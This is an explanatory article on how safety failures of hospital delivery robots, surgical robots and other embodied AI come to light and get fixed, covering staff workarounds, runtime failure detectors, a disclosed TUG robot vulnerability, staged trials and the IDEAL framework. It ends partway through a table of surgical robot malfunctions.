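# How safety failures of robots and other embodied AI are found and fixed in real use

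## What is an embodied AI system, and why do some failures appear only in use?

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, acts physically, and is controlled at least partly by software that takes its rules from training data rather than from a programmer. Driverless cars are examples, as are some robots that carry hospital supplies or help in operations. Many other robots are not. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in the field, that robotics also includes machines that repeat a fixed program or that a person steers remotely. In embodied AI, learned perception and planning lead to movement, the movement changes the surroundings, and the sensors detect the change. An image-recognition model that is harmless on a screen can become dangerous once motors act on its output, because a moving machine can make an error worse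 before anyone corrects it.

Deployment means use for real work, among people who are not there to test the machine. A failure is any behaviour that violates a requirement for safe operation, whether or not it hurts anyone. For example, a robot that stops in front of a fire exit has failed even if nobody needs the exit that day. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Legal terms are narrower. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A robot can meet every specification and still block a corridor. An adverse event is a death, injury or malfunction associated with a device, whether or not the device caused it, so some near misses are adverse events too. Manufacturers must report a malfunction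 that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

Irreversible harm is harm that no later correction or compensation can undo, such as death or a stroke. It only partly overlaps with the legal category of serious injury. Serious injury includes permanent damage, which FDA equates with irreversible damage, but also life-threatening injuries that the patient recovers from and injuries that a surgeon treats in time to prevent permanent damage.

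### The machines at work in hospitals

Delivery robots carry medicines, blood samples, linen and meals. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a typical one, the Zhisaila C2. Pharmacy staff load infusion bags into compartments sorted by ward and choose the destination on a screen. The robot then drives itself along preprogrammed routes at up to two metres a second. Such robots usually give way to people. The drug carrier in *Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* stops and waits when it catches up with a slower walker.

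Surgical robots range from remote-controlled instruments to machines that cut bone by themselves. With the best-known, the da Vinci system, a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments inside the patient.

AI-assisted surgical navigation is a borderline case of embodied AI. A navigation system tracks the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient. In its simplest form, it has no moving parts that touch anyone. The surgeon does the cutting, but may cut in the wrong place if the screen shows the wrong position.

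Care and monitoring robots include telepresence machines, which let a doctor see and speak to a patient from elsewhere, and rehabilitation robots, which guide a patient's limbs through exercises. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Mir, Nishwa and Lee, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of AI-equipped robots in surgery, rehabilitation, hospital logistics and telepresence. One telepresence robot, CareDo, completed 87% of its planned clinical tasks in COVID-19 isolation wards, but the telepresence studies contained little direct evidence on patients' health.

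### How much surgical robots do by themselves

Engineers grade surgical robots on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied one version of the scale to the US market. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 distinct surgical robots that the FDA had cleared by December 2023.

| Level | Who plans | Who acts | Robots |
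|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon, without a robot | Not counted |
| 1: robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon, who controls every movement of the robot | 42 |
| 2: task autonomy | Surgeon, who supplies the settings | Robot, for one preprogrammed task | 4 |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Robot proposes plans for this patient; surgeon picks or revises one | Robot, under supervision | 3 |
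| 4: high-level autonomy | Robot picks the best plan; surgeon approves it | Robot, which can finish without the surgeon | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | Robot, without approval | Robot | 0 |

Most cleared surgical robots (86%) are at level 1, the lowest level that involves a robot. That percentage counts models, so a model that surgeons use every day counts the same as one that hardly anyone bought. The higher ratings are also open to argument. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants while the surgeon watches, at level 3. *Surgery 4.0* rates autonomous bone milling at level 4 because the robot removes the bone itself once the surgeon has validated the plan. Autonomous work on soft tissue, by contrast, remains experimental, according to *The robotic PIANO*, a more recent review.

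A robot's level of autonomy doesn't show whether it uses machine learning. The TSolution One acts largely on its own, yet its maker declares no machine learning, while Brainlab's Cirq, a level 1 robot, has machine-learning features. Of the 49 robots, Lee and colleagues found only two whose FDA submissions mentioned machine learning, and three more whose makers advertised it on their websites but not in the FDA summaries. In the two robots whose submissions mentioned it, machine learning helps with tasks such as moving the camera, taking measurements and matching the patient's body to a scan.

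So most surgical robots in this count are remote-controlled tools and not, strictly speaking, embodied AI. The same is true of delivery robots that follow fixed routes and stop by fixed rules. Much of the safety record from hospitals concerns these kinds of machines. It is good evidence of how hospitals and manufacturers discover failures, but much weaker evidence of how learned software fails. Driverless cars do depend on learned software, so they provide some of the missing evidence.

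### Why laboratory tests miss failures

A test covers only the conditions its designers thought of, and they often choose convenient ones. Mir and colleagues report very high success rates for hospital robots that navigate without help, but they note that one team tested its robots in controlled corridors with obstacles in set positions, and another in quarantine zones with little foot traffic. Surgical robots often go on sale with no clinical test on record. Lee and colleagues found clinical data for only 19 of 49 surgical robots.

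Some conditions are too rare to appear in a test of typical length. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips will probably not occur in a trial of 500. Hospitals also produce odd combinations of ordinary things. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) lists 78 barriers to the use of robots and similar technology, based on 53 hours that a researcher spent watching nurses at a medical centre in New England. The researcher saw a full rubbish bag lying in a doorway, and a patient who set off for the toilet with a walking frame and asked for a wheelchair halfway there. Even this list favours common situations, because the observations took place on day shifts and ended once further sessions revealed nothing new.

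Hospital wards differ in layout, Wi-Fi coverage and pace of work. In that same medical centre, one unit was a long narrow hallway, another was U-shaped, a third consisted of separate pods, and the Wi-Fi did not reach the corners of the emergency department. Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* summarises a 2008 study by Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi of a delivery robot that several hospital units shared. Staff in the post-natal unit, where emergencies were less frequent and someone was always on hand to load the linen, got on with the robot better than staff elsewhere. A trial in that unit alone would have given too favourable a picture of how the robot fared across the hospital.

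People also change their behaviour once a robot arrives, which is hard to observe in a laboratory without staff who have years of established habits. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) describes a Danish hospital that installed mobile robots in 2016 to haul heavy carts through its basement for the kitchen staff. The robots stopped whenever a person or object came too close. If they could not get round an obstacle, they waited for it to go away, which could last until the battery ran down. By 2020, half of the 16 kitchen workers in the study were doing the robots' work themselves. Some of the porters, who shared the hallways but gained nothing from the robots, switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. When a robot did not arrive, the kitchen staff could not tell whether it had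 broken down or a colleague had stopped it.

The hospital had run no pilot, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think one might have exposed these problems in time. They are probably right about the stopping, since the robots were working as designed and a week in the basement would have shown it. A short pilot might still have missed the sabotage, which grew out of repeated frustration. Staff also adapt to remedies. The emergency department in New England spent $23,000 tethering its equipment cables so that nurses would stop taking them, and within about two weeks someone had cut many of them loose with surgical shears.

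The last cause lies in the connections between parts. Valner, Masnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments*, describe a robot that carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. The robot could steer round moving people, and separate fleet software gave it destinations and opened the doors. When a narrow hallway filled up, the robot should have waited in a safe spot until it cleared. Although both parts worked, the system had no way to detect congestion or report it to the fleet software. More generally, Feng and colleagues divide an embodied system into four layers (physical parts, operating software, decision-making algorithms, and remote data and update services) and argue that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. Engineers can therefore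 miss a fault even when every layer passes its own tests.

### The cycle from exposure to recheck

Such failures are found and fixed in a cycle of six steps: expose, detect, report, diagnose, correct and recheck. A hypothetical hospital shows how the steps connect. It has 20 robots that deliver medicine, making a total of 1,000 trips a day. Pharmacy staff load the robots, which then drive along set routes. Machine-learning software classifies each obstacle as a person or an object. The robot waits for a person, but steers around an object or requests another route from the fleet software.

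One Monday, because of building work, staff on the third floor start to park spare beds in a corridor, some with a blanket hanging over the side. No test included such a bed. The robots now meet it several times a day, and that is the exposure step. (Exposure also names the amount of use, here the number of trips, by which one divides incidents to get a rate.)

The software mistakes a draped bed for a person standing still, so the robot waits. A second robot pulls up behind it. No alarm goes off, because the robot logs its status as "waiting for pedestrian", which is normal. A porter pushes both robots aside, and a nurse walks down the corridor to fetch the medicine. This happens nine times in four days. The staff's workarounds keep patients supplied, but they also hide the failure from anyone who could fix it.

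On Friday an antibiotic reaches a patient 40 minutes late. The patient is unharmed, so the event is a near miss, and the nurse reports it with the time, the place and the robot's number. Engineers need those details to find this one wait among the thousands in the logs. With a more urgent drug, the same delay could have caused irreversible harm, and the report would then have helped only later patients.

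A gap in the Wi-Fi, an error in the map or a flat battery could also have left the robot standing in the corridor. The engineers rule these out using the stored camera images, which show the blanket. They trace the second robot's presence to the fleet software, which kept sending robots into the corridor because it had no rule for treating a long wait as a blockage. The hospital also contributed by parking beds there, which nobody had thought to tell the manufacturer.

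The quickest fix is to move the beds, which the ward does that afternoon without any programming. The manufacturer takes three weeks to make the other changes. It adds pictures of draped beds to the training data and limits any wait by the robot to two minutes. If it is still waiting after two minutes, the robot enters a fallback state, the condition a system adopts when it can no longer operate safely. Here, the robot moves to the wall and calls a member of staff, while the fleet software closes the corridor to other robots.

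Nobody reports a blocked corridor on the third floor in the following month. But the beds were gone before the new software arrived, so the lack of reports does not show that the software works. To recheck the fix, the engineers have to run the old recordings through the new version, then put a draped bed back in the corridor and test an empty robot there with someone standing by. They also have to check where the robots go when a corridor closes. The detour goes through the lift lobby, one of the places where Valner and colleagues advise that robots spend as little time as possible, and nobody has tested the fleet under the new conditions there.

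## How do failures of robots in hospitals come to light?

In the hypothetical hospital, staff pushed the stranded robots aside for four days before a nurse reported a late antibiotic. Real failures come to light when staff stop relying on a robot, researchers watch it at work, an operator notices something odd on a screen, software raises an alarm, or an outsider finds a weakness before anything has gone wrong. Formal incident reports usually begin with one of these.

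### Staff who work around the robot

Staff are often the first to encounter a failure, and they often respond by doing the robot's job themselves, as the Danish kitchen workers did with their carts. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed 26 employees at that hospital in May 2020 and watched two of the robots on their rounds. The hospital and the robots' developers had already tried one remedy, marking robot lanes on the floor at the hallway junctions so that people would know where the robots would drive. But the robots left the lanes whenever they had to get round a porter's truck, a cyclist or a box on the floor, and they often drove down the middle of the hallway.

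The staff did not realise that a box in the hallway could strand a robot, or that the robots stopped to avoid hitting things, and some left boxes there themselves. A workaround is therefore good evidence of a problem but poor evidence of its cause.

In *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024) looked for such problems across many hospitals. They searched one database for research published since 2009 on how hospital employees experience and view robots, screened 501 articles and included 40 studies. Nine of the 40 are reviews, and many of the rest rely on interviews or surveys.

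In a review by Rasmussen and colleagues, five studies reported that robots added to the workload and to the number of errors. Four of them looked at actual robots: delivery robots in two American studies, a bedside robot in South Korea and a pharmacy robot in Britain. In the fifth, researchers asked children's nurses in Taiwan about robots they might work with one day, so any errors were ones the nurses expected. Rasmussen and colleagues express high confidence in the finding, but they also list seven studies in which staff valued robots for reducing their workload. The Taiwanese study appears in both lists. The review doesn't give a failure rate because it covers experiences and opinions, not numbers of trips and incidents.

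The review also includes a study of employees who took over a robot's tasks and then refused to use it again. "If I want something done, I will do it myself," one of them said. This is probably not a second case, because Tornbjerg, Kanstrup and two colleagues wrote that study too, and it is also about kitchen and service staff at a Danish hospital. In three other studies, some staff rejected robots altogether, but Rasmussen and colleagues connect this with attitudes such as fear of losing their jobs, so a refusal doesn't by itself show that a robot has failed.

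Some failures affect people who are not using the robot. Rasmussen and colleagues quote a nurse from *The secret lives of Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) at a Norwegian hospital* (2021), who was in a lift with a patient from the recovery unit when a robot's call overrode hers. The lift took them to the basement, where they had to wait until the robot had finished. The event came to light because a researcher asked. If the hospital had deliberately given robots priority, a fault log would not have recorded it.

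Staff are less likely to report the faults of a robot they like. Four studies in the review suggest that people put up with inconvenience from a robot if they find it useful. One of them, on pharmacy delivery robots in intensive care, is also among the five that reported extra work and errors. Staff may also be unsure who is responsible for a fault. In two studies, opinions differed on whether nurses and doctors or the robot's manufacturer should answer for its mistakes. And staff can't work around a failure they can't see, such as when a robot nearly hits someone on another floor but still delivers on time.

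### Researchers on the ward

An outside observer can ask about problems that staff have stopped mentioning, but only during the visit. Observers can predict many failures this way but will see very few happen. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, a study of nurses' work in New England, covered 53 hours of observation in 16 sessions. The researchers had hoped to describe how nurses currently use robots, but they found so few examples that they studied the obstacles robots would face instead. The observer looked away when a patient needed privacy, and the study excluded staff who were caring for children or psychiatric patients.

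Longer studies of robots at work are rare. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) cites a review of 96 studies of human-robot interaction, only five of which had people meet the robot more than once. The paper's own study lasted ten months, in a ward in Spain for elderly patients with bone and joint conditions. Staff first tried a remote-controlled prototype and helped decide what the robot should do. The finished robot then patrolled the ward by itself, day and night, for two months.

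Even after so much preparation, staff found new needs and practical faults during the final two months. Some used the robot a lot and became disillusioned, while others never took it up. A single demonstration would have missed the disillusionment because it takes time to develop.

Gebellí and Ros also suspect that staff behaved differently because someone was regularly observing them. They describe something like a placebo effect, in which the robot's presence seemed to benefit staff and patients despite problems with its performance. Satisfaction surveys could therefore miss failures, since people who feel safer because a robot is patrolling may not notice what it overlooks. One of the study's two listed affiliations is PAL Robotics, a robot manufacturer, but the pair still published the robot's shortcomings.

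Engineers look at the machinery, so they find different problems from those social researchers find. Valner and colleagues tested a robot that delivered blood samples at Tartu University Hospital, a TIAGo made by PAL Robotics. They call the test a deployment of a mixed robot fleet, but the TIAGo was the only robot in the hospital, and the team ran two different models together only in a test environment. They do not report how long the hospital trial lasted or how many deliveries and failures there were, so their work shows what kinds of things went wrong but not how often.

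The robot had to pass through two doors, cross a busy hallway and stop at the laboratory's window. Many of the problems came from outside the robot. The doors had no computer controls, so the team built small motorized devices, one to swipe a key card at the first door and one to trigger a hand sensor at the other. The devices ran out of power, and the first left its key card exposed. Maps of large areas came out skewed, and the team warns that maps can also show obstacles that do not exist, such as a blocked patch in the middle of a hallway. The hospital's public Wi-Fi had weaker coverage than the mobile network, so the engineers used the mobile network after checking it for dead zones. Laboratory staff had to leave their work to fetch the samples. The team concluded that staff must be able to stop a robot and get it out of the way in an emergency, which is harder if the robot is heavy.

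The building had only one robot, so the trial could not show how two robots would behave when they met in that hallway. The team was also testing its own system and was ready to fix whatever broke. A hospital that buys robots has no such team on site, and when it stops using them, the lessons may never become public. Gebellí and Ros mention the delivery robot Moxi, which made more than 150,000 trips for pharmacy staff. American hospitals used it for long periods, in one case from December 2021 to April 2023. Gebellí and Ros found no published reasons for ending its use, so other hospitals cannot find out whether safety was a factor.

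### Watching from a distance

A remote operator can follow a robot through the whole building but sees only what the system transmits. The Danish kitchen staff had a tablet that showed where each robot was but not what it was doing, so someone still had to go and look.

The Tartu system gave the operator more information. Fleet software showed the robots in a web browser. Staff pressed a button on the robot's touchscreen when they had loaded or unloaded it, so the software could track whether the robot was busy with a handover. But an operator can lose track of a robot that enters a network dead zone, even though it may still be moving among people.

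Cameras fill some of these gaps. Aethon's TUG, a delivery robot that dozens of American hospitals have bought, had a web portal that showed each robot's status, maps of the hospital, and pictures and video from the robots, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. Such a picture could have shown an operator that the "pedestrian" in the hypothetical corridor was a bed with a blanket. But one security researcher estimated that most hospitals that use TUGs have two or three dozen of them. Nobody can watch that many videos closely, so operators need some signal of which robot to look at.

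### Automatic failure detectors

A runtime failure detector is software that checks a robot while it works and raises an alarm when a task seems to be going wrong. Much recent research concerns robots that run on a learned policy, a model that turns camera images, and often an instruction in words, into movements. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes what these detectors have in common. Each one computes a failure score at every moment and raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a set threshold.

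Some scores measure how unfamiliar the input is. A draped bed, for example, should score high for a robot whose software learned from pictures of clear corridors. Other scores measure how much the robot's successive plans conflict. Many learned policies plan a short series of movements, carry out some of them and then plan again. The score rises when the new plan contradicts the old one instead of continuing it, for example by switching from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector that works this way.

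To choose a threshold, engineers run the robot many times in ordinary conditions and record the highest score in each run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the level that 90% of these scores do not exceed. If all of those runs were successful, a new successful run in the same conditions has about a 10% chance of causing a false alarm. In the hypothetical hospital, where the robots make 1,000 trips a day, there would be about 100 false alarms daily, and staff would probably learn to ignore them.

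Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more failures. Speed alone is a poor measure of how good a detector is. One that raises an alarm at the start of every run catches every failure instantly but is useless. One that rarely raises an alarm can also have a short average detection time, because the average includes only the failures it caught.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when a score for the robot's observations and a score for its planned actions are both too high. It would not raise an alarm for a robot that drives steadily past an unfamiliar poster, but it would also miss a robot that mistook a draped bed for a person and consistently planned to wait.

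The statistical guarantee in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* applies when new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, but hospitals need a failure detector most when conditions change. If engineers calibrate a detector only on successful runs, they can estimate how often it will raise a false alarm, but not how many failures it will miss.

Tests on real robots give some idea of the failures that detectors miss. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) used two tasks, one at a stove and one with cups, to test detectors that read signals from inside the policy's neural network. The table gives results for the best detector on each task. Separation is the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

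| Task | Failures caught | Separation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stove | 8 of 11 | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00) |
| Cups | 8 of 14 | 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90) |

Each of these detectors raised one false alarm. On the stove task, that was one in eight successful attempts. On failing attempts at that task, the alarm typically came two seconds before the operator stepped in. It could save more time in a hospital, where nobody watches each robot that closely. But the samples are small, and the result for the cups is consistent with guessing. A different detector performed best on each task, so an engineer choosing one beforehand might have done worse.

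On the cups task, the detector caught all six attempts that failed at the second cup but none of the four that failed at the first. Those four ended before the robot reached any situation the detector had learned to evaluate. A detector of this kind can therefore miss failures that happen early.

The failures a detector catches also depend on what it scores. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores. One works well when a robot in an unfamiliar situation makes fast, jerky movements. The other is better at catching a robot that endlessly retries the same action or falls back on a default movement that does not fit the scene. In a hospital, catching endless retries may be more useful, because a robot that is stuck and moving gently looks harmless from a distance.

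All these detectors look for task failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* counts a failure from the moment the robot makes an obvious mistake, such as a bad grasp or placement, or makes so little progress that someone has to intervene. By that standard, a robot succeeds even if it forces a patient with a walking frame against the wall while delivering medicine on time. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that unsafe behaviour can continue even when the robot completes its task, and that an early error can stay hidden until a much later step. They also say that methods that make a robot stop or ask for help when it is uncertain are still immature. For now, these failure detectors could help an operator decide which video to watch, but relying on them as the only safeguard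 would be risky.

### Outside security researchers

Security researchers can find a weakness in a robot that has never misbehaved. In December 2021, Cynerio, a healthcare cybersecurity company, was auditing the network of a hospital that used TUG robots when one of its researchers noticed unusual traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors. The researcher followed it to a web portal with maps and videos, and then found five vulnerabilities in the server that controls the robots.

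The most serious of the five flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. According to CyberScoop, an attacker could have cancelled a robot's tasks, interfered with lifts or opened the robots' medicine drawers. The attacker would have needed little skill. The danger was greatest in hospitals that had connected the system to the open internet, although the system did not need that connection.

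From January 2022, Cynerio worked with Aethon through the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities so that manufacturers can prepare fixes before the vulnerabilities become public. Cynerio announced the vulnerabilities in April, when a patch was already available. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* credits two Cynerio researchers, Asher Brass and Daniel Brodie, with the report, and states that Aethon checked every site using the product to make sure that firewalls were active and to install the new software, Version 24.

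Cynerio and Aethon both said they had no evidence of an attack. But Cynerio said someone could have used the robots to gather information about patients. Aethon replied that its system did not handle sensitive data and that the vulnerability would not have exposed patients' data. CISA lists the exposure of sensitive information among the possible consequences, and video from a hospital corridor can show who is a patient there. Cynerio had a commercial interest in making the problem sound alarming, and gave the vulnerabilities the catchy name "JekyllBot:5". But CISA's advisory also warns that an attacker could have taken full control of the robots' functions.

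The other channels probably would not have found these weaknesses. The robots were still making their deliveries, so there was no failure for staff to work around or for a detector to pick up. But the discovery depended on one hospital commissioning an audit and one researcher following up odd network traffic, although Brodie estimated that thousands of TUGs were in service at the time. Security researchers also look for what an attacker could do, which is only a small part of what can go wrong. For example, an audit of the Danish robots' network would not have revealed that porters were pouring food into them.

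### Harm without contact

Some harm leaves no trace in the robot's own data. On the evening of 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies was looking at her phone on a street in Macau when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. According to Lusa's *Macau* (2026), the police said that the robot had not touched or injured her, but that she felt ill and needed hospital treatment. She then went home and did not pursue the matter. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) describes the video that made the incident famous, in which the robot waves its arms at her as she shouts that it is making her heart race.

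The robot belonged to a tutoring centre, which used it for advertising. An employee operating it nearby told the police that he was carrying out a test. The head of the centre said that the robot was following programmed instructions under remote supervision (The Indian Express, 2026). By his account, the woman had stopped on a narrow pavement, the robot waited behind her, and its lights may have startled her when she turned round. He had an obvious interest in defending the robot. If he is right, it did what the hospital drug carrier described earlier does when it catches up with a slower walker.

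A bumper or force sensor would have registered nothing, because there was no collision. According to The Indian Express, the model also has depth cameras and obstacle-avoidance software, which could have worked perfectly, since the robot did avoid her. A detector for stalled tasks might have recorded the wait, but would have had no basis for classifying it as harm. She was frightened even though the operator was present.

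This happened on a street with a non-medical robot, but it could also happen in a hospital, where many people are frail and some are confused or half asleep when a machine comes up behind them. This kind of harm comes to light only if someone sees how the person reacts or the person complains. The Macau police found out because someone called for help. If the woman had recovered without help and walked home, the operator could have recorded the test as successful.

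## What can a staged trial reveal, and what does it miss?

The woman in Macau came across a robot on an ordinary street, during what its operator called a test. A staged trial puts a machine among people more carefully, through a sequence of tests in which exposure or autonomy increases only after set conditions are met. The early stages put nobody at risk, and the later ones involve a few people before many.

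### From simulation to wider use

Suppose the hypothetical hospital wants to install new driving software on its 20 delivery robots. It could stage the trial like this (the numbers are only examples):

| Stage | What the new software does | Condition for starting | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Drives virtual robots round a computer model of the hospital | Engineers have listed the known hazards and put them in the model | A virtual robot hits a person |
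| Shadow mode | Receives live data from working robots but controls nothing | 100,000 virtual trips without a collision | The software would have driven at someone |
| Supervised use | Drives two robots, each with an attendant | Engineers can explain every serious disagreement with the old software | An attendant has to prevent a collision |
| Limited use | Drives the same two robots on one ward, without attendants | 500 supervised trips in which nobody had to prevent harm | An injury, or a blocked emergency route |
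| Wider use | Drives all 20 robots across the hospital | Two months on the first ward without a serious near miss | More than one serious near miss in 10,000 trips |

The conditions for starting a stage keep the team from moving on too early, and the stopping rules determine when it halts or goes back a stage. The team should write both before the trial begins, because people who have spent a year on a robot can easily find reasons to discount a near miss. The stopping rules should cover near misses as well as injuries, so that the team can act before someone is hurt. They should also list who can stop the trial, and the list should include the nurses.

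Simulation is the easiest place to find a failure, because engineers can send a virtual robot past a thousand draped beds overnight, varying the position and lighting. But they have to think of including a draped bed in the first place. They also write the rules for how virtual people walk, and a virtual porter will pour food into a robot only if someone programs that behavior.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode replaces some of these guesses with real data. The old software keeps driving while the new software receives the same camera images and records what it would have done. Engineers then study the cases where the two differ. For example, the old software might steer round a draped bed where the new software would have waited for it to move, as if it were a person. The records would show this difference the first time a robot passed the bed, without delaying a delivery of medicine.

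The method misses mistakes that both versions make, because they produce no disagreement to study. So someone also has to check a sample of the agreements.

A deeper problem is that the new software's decisions are never carried out. If it would have turned left and the old software turns right, the next image shows the view from the right. From then on, the recording gives little information about what would have happened on the left. Shadow mode is therefore good at exposing errors of perception, such as mistaking a bed for a person, but poor at exposing errors that build up over a series of movements. The problem is worse in surgery, because each cut changes the tissue for the next one. Shadow mode also can't show whether the new software's movements would annoy people on the ward.

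US regulators have begun to discuss the method. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. It proposes laboratory benchmarks followed by "clinical confirmation" that the device performs as intended. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for confirmation range from tests on old patient records, through shadow deployment, to a full study that follows new patients. The paper doesn't commit FDA to anything, and it covers generative AI in general, not robots. Shadow deployment can come close to real use for a chatbot that advises a doctor, but it doesn't test a robot's movements.

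### What an attendant hides

In supervised use, the machine acts while someone stands ready to step in. *Study protocol for the implementation and evaluation of a digital-robotic-based intervention* (Ohneberg, Warmbein and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for such a trial, called REsPonSe, on a 16-bed German hospital ward where patients receive radioactive treatment. Patients would use a phone app to ask for items like drinks and cool packs, and a robot would bring the items to the door of the room. Nurses would walk less and be exposed to less radiation.

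The pilot was to last six months. Throughout, the robot would run only when trained staff from the company that developed it were present to intervene at once if something went wrong. In an emergency, it would drive to the nearest safe spot on the ward, or someone could press a button and push it aside.

These are sensible precautions, but an expert who is always nearby can make the robot look better than it is. Ohneberg and colleagues planned to record the time and type of each request, who or what carried it out, and whether it succeeded. For the robot, they also planned to record the duration and distance of each trip, and they expected to learn from error messages. Their list of data does not include how often the developer's staff stepped in, so a delivery could be recorded as a success even if one of them had moved a box out of the robot's way.

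A log of interventions would solve part of this if it recorded the reason for each one and what the robot would probably have done otherwise. It would still leave out the help that attendants give without noticing, such as moving a trolley before the robot gets there because they know it struggles with trolleys. Meanwhile, the nurses get no practice dealing with a stranded robot.

The researchers planned to observe nurses for six shifts at each of five points, from before the app arrived to "routine use". But the developer's staff would still be present in that last period, so it would not show what becomes routine after they leave. The ward may also be easy for a robot, because patients usually spend two or three days isolated in their rooms, which probably keeps the corridor quiet. The study excluded patients who could not give informed consent, some of whom might react to a robot in unexpected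 ways.

The plan includes interviews with patients and two group discussions with nurses, one early in the pilot and one at the end, which could recover some of what the logs would miss. For example, a nurse might well mention that the man from the robot company spent the afternoon moving trolleys.

### Taking the safety driver out

Self-driving car companies face the same problem, but they treat removing the supervisor as its own stage. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A hospital pilot can lack this stage, in which case the robot first works unsupervised the day after the project ends and the developer's staff leave.

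When a safety driver takes over, engineers call it a disengagement. The number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety because nervous drivers take over more often than trusting ones. It's more useful to ask what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Engineers can estimate this by replaying the recorded scene in simulation without the takeover. But once the simulated car departs from what the real car did, a model has to supply the other road users' reactions, so the estimate depends partly on how accurate that model is.

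Driverless operation then reveals small jobs that the driver had been doing and that may never appear in a disengagement log, such as closing a door that a passenger left open or answering a police officer's question. The car also needs a different fallback state. When it is uncertain, it can no longer hand control to a driver, so it has to stop somewhere by itself, and a stop that meets the car's own safety criteria may still block an ambulance.

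Hospitals could copy this step for delivery robots. A robot could first run on its own in one corridor at night, much as a driverless car might start in one district, while someone nearby logs every problem and intervenes only if a person is at risk. Delivery robots suit this approach because most move slowly and can usually stop without hurting anyone.

A level 1 surgical robot does nothing without its surgeon, so a trial has no supervisor to remove. A surgeon overseeing a robot that mills bone by itself could intervene less and less often, but would still be in the room. The surgeon's presence protects the patient only if the surgeon can recognise an error and stop the robot before it cuts too far, and staying alert becomes harder after a long run of good operations.

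### The surgeons' version: IDEAL

Surgeons have their own sequence of stages, called IDEAL, for evaluating new operations and devices. The name stands for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term monitoring, and a preclinical stage 0 comes before these.

| Stage | Question | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | Is the robot ready for a first patient? | Bench tests, simulation, animals, cadavers |
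| 1: Idea | Can a surgeon do the operation with it at all? | One patient or a handful |
| 2a: Development | What should change in the robot or the technique? | A small series, with every change on record |
| 2b: Exploration | Do other surgeons and hospitals get similar results, and how long do they take to learn? | A larger series at several hospitals |
| 3: Assessment | Is it better than the treatment patients get now? | A comparative study, randomised if possible |
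| 4: Long-term monitoring | Which harms are rare or appear late? | Registries and routine records |

*The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez, Khan et al., 2024) adapts the framework to robots. Marcus and colleagues argue that robots are hard to evaluate because they keep changing during development, can disrupt the wider health system, and increasingly work together with AI. Researchers running a comparative study therefore have to allow for the setting and for surgeons' learning curves. Otherwise they may compare a surgeon's tenth robotic operation with her thousandth conventional one and attribute the difference to the robot. For long-term monitoring, Marcus and colleagues want open consortiums that pool data from real use, and they say the field still needs standard measures.

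The framework is a set of expert recommendations, not evidence that robots evaluated this way harm fewer patients. Changing software also remains a problem, because a comparative trial can take years and the manufacturer may be selling another version by the time the results are published.

Unlike the engineers' stages, IDEAL addresses whether patients would have been better off without the robot. Answering that requires a comparison, because stopping rules only limit harm. A delivery robot could pass through all five stages in the first table without triggering a stopping rule and still be worse than a porter with a trolley.

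### What a second hospital adds

*Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (Abendstein, Prugger and colleagues, 2024) is an exploration-stage study of the Senhance surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console, controls separate robotic arms and steers the camera by eye movement. The study covers 295 operations to remove the uterus, 236 at Klaipeda in Lithuania and 59 at Feldkirch in Austria. It counts an event as a malfunction if the robot stopped the operation, and as a limitation if the robot interfered without stopping it.

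| | Klaipeda | Feldkirch |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 236 | 59 |
| Malfunctions | 8 (3.4%) | 2 (3.4%) |
| Limited motion | 74 (31.4%) | 1 (1.7%) |
| Collisions | 23 (9.7%) | 0 |
| Changes to another technique | 1 (0.4%) | 2 (3.4%) |
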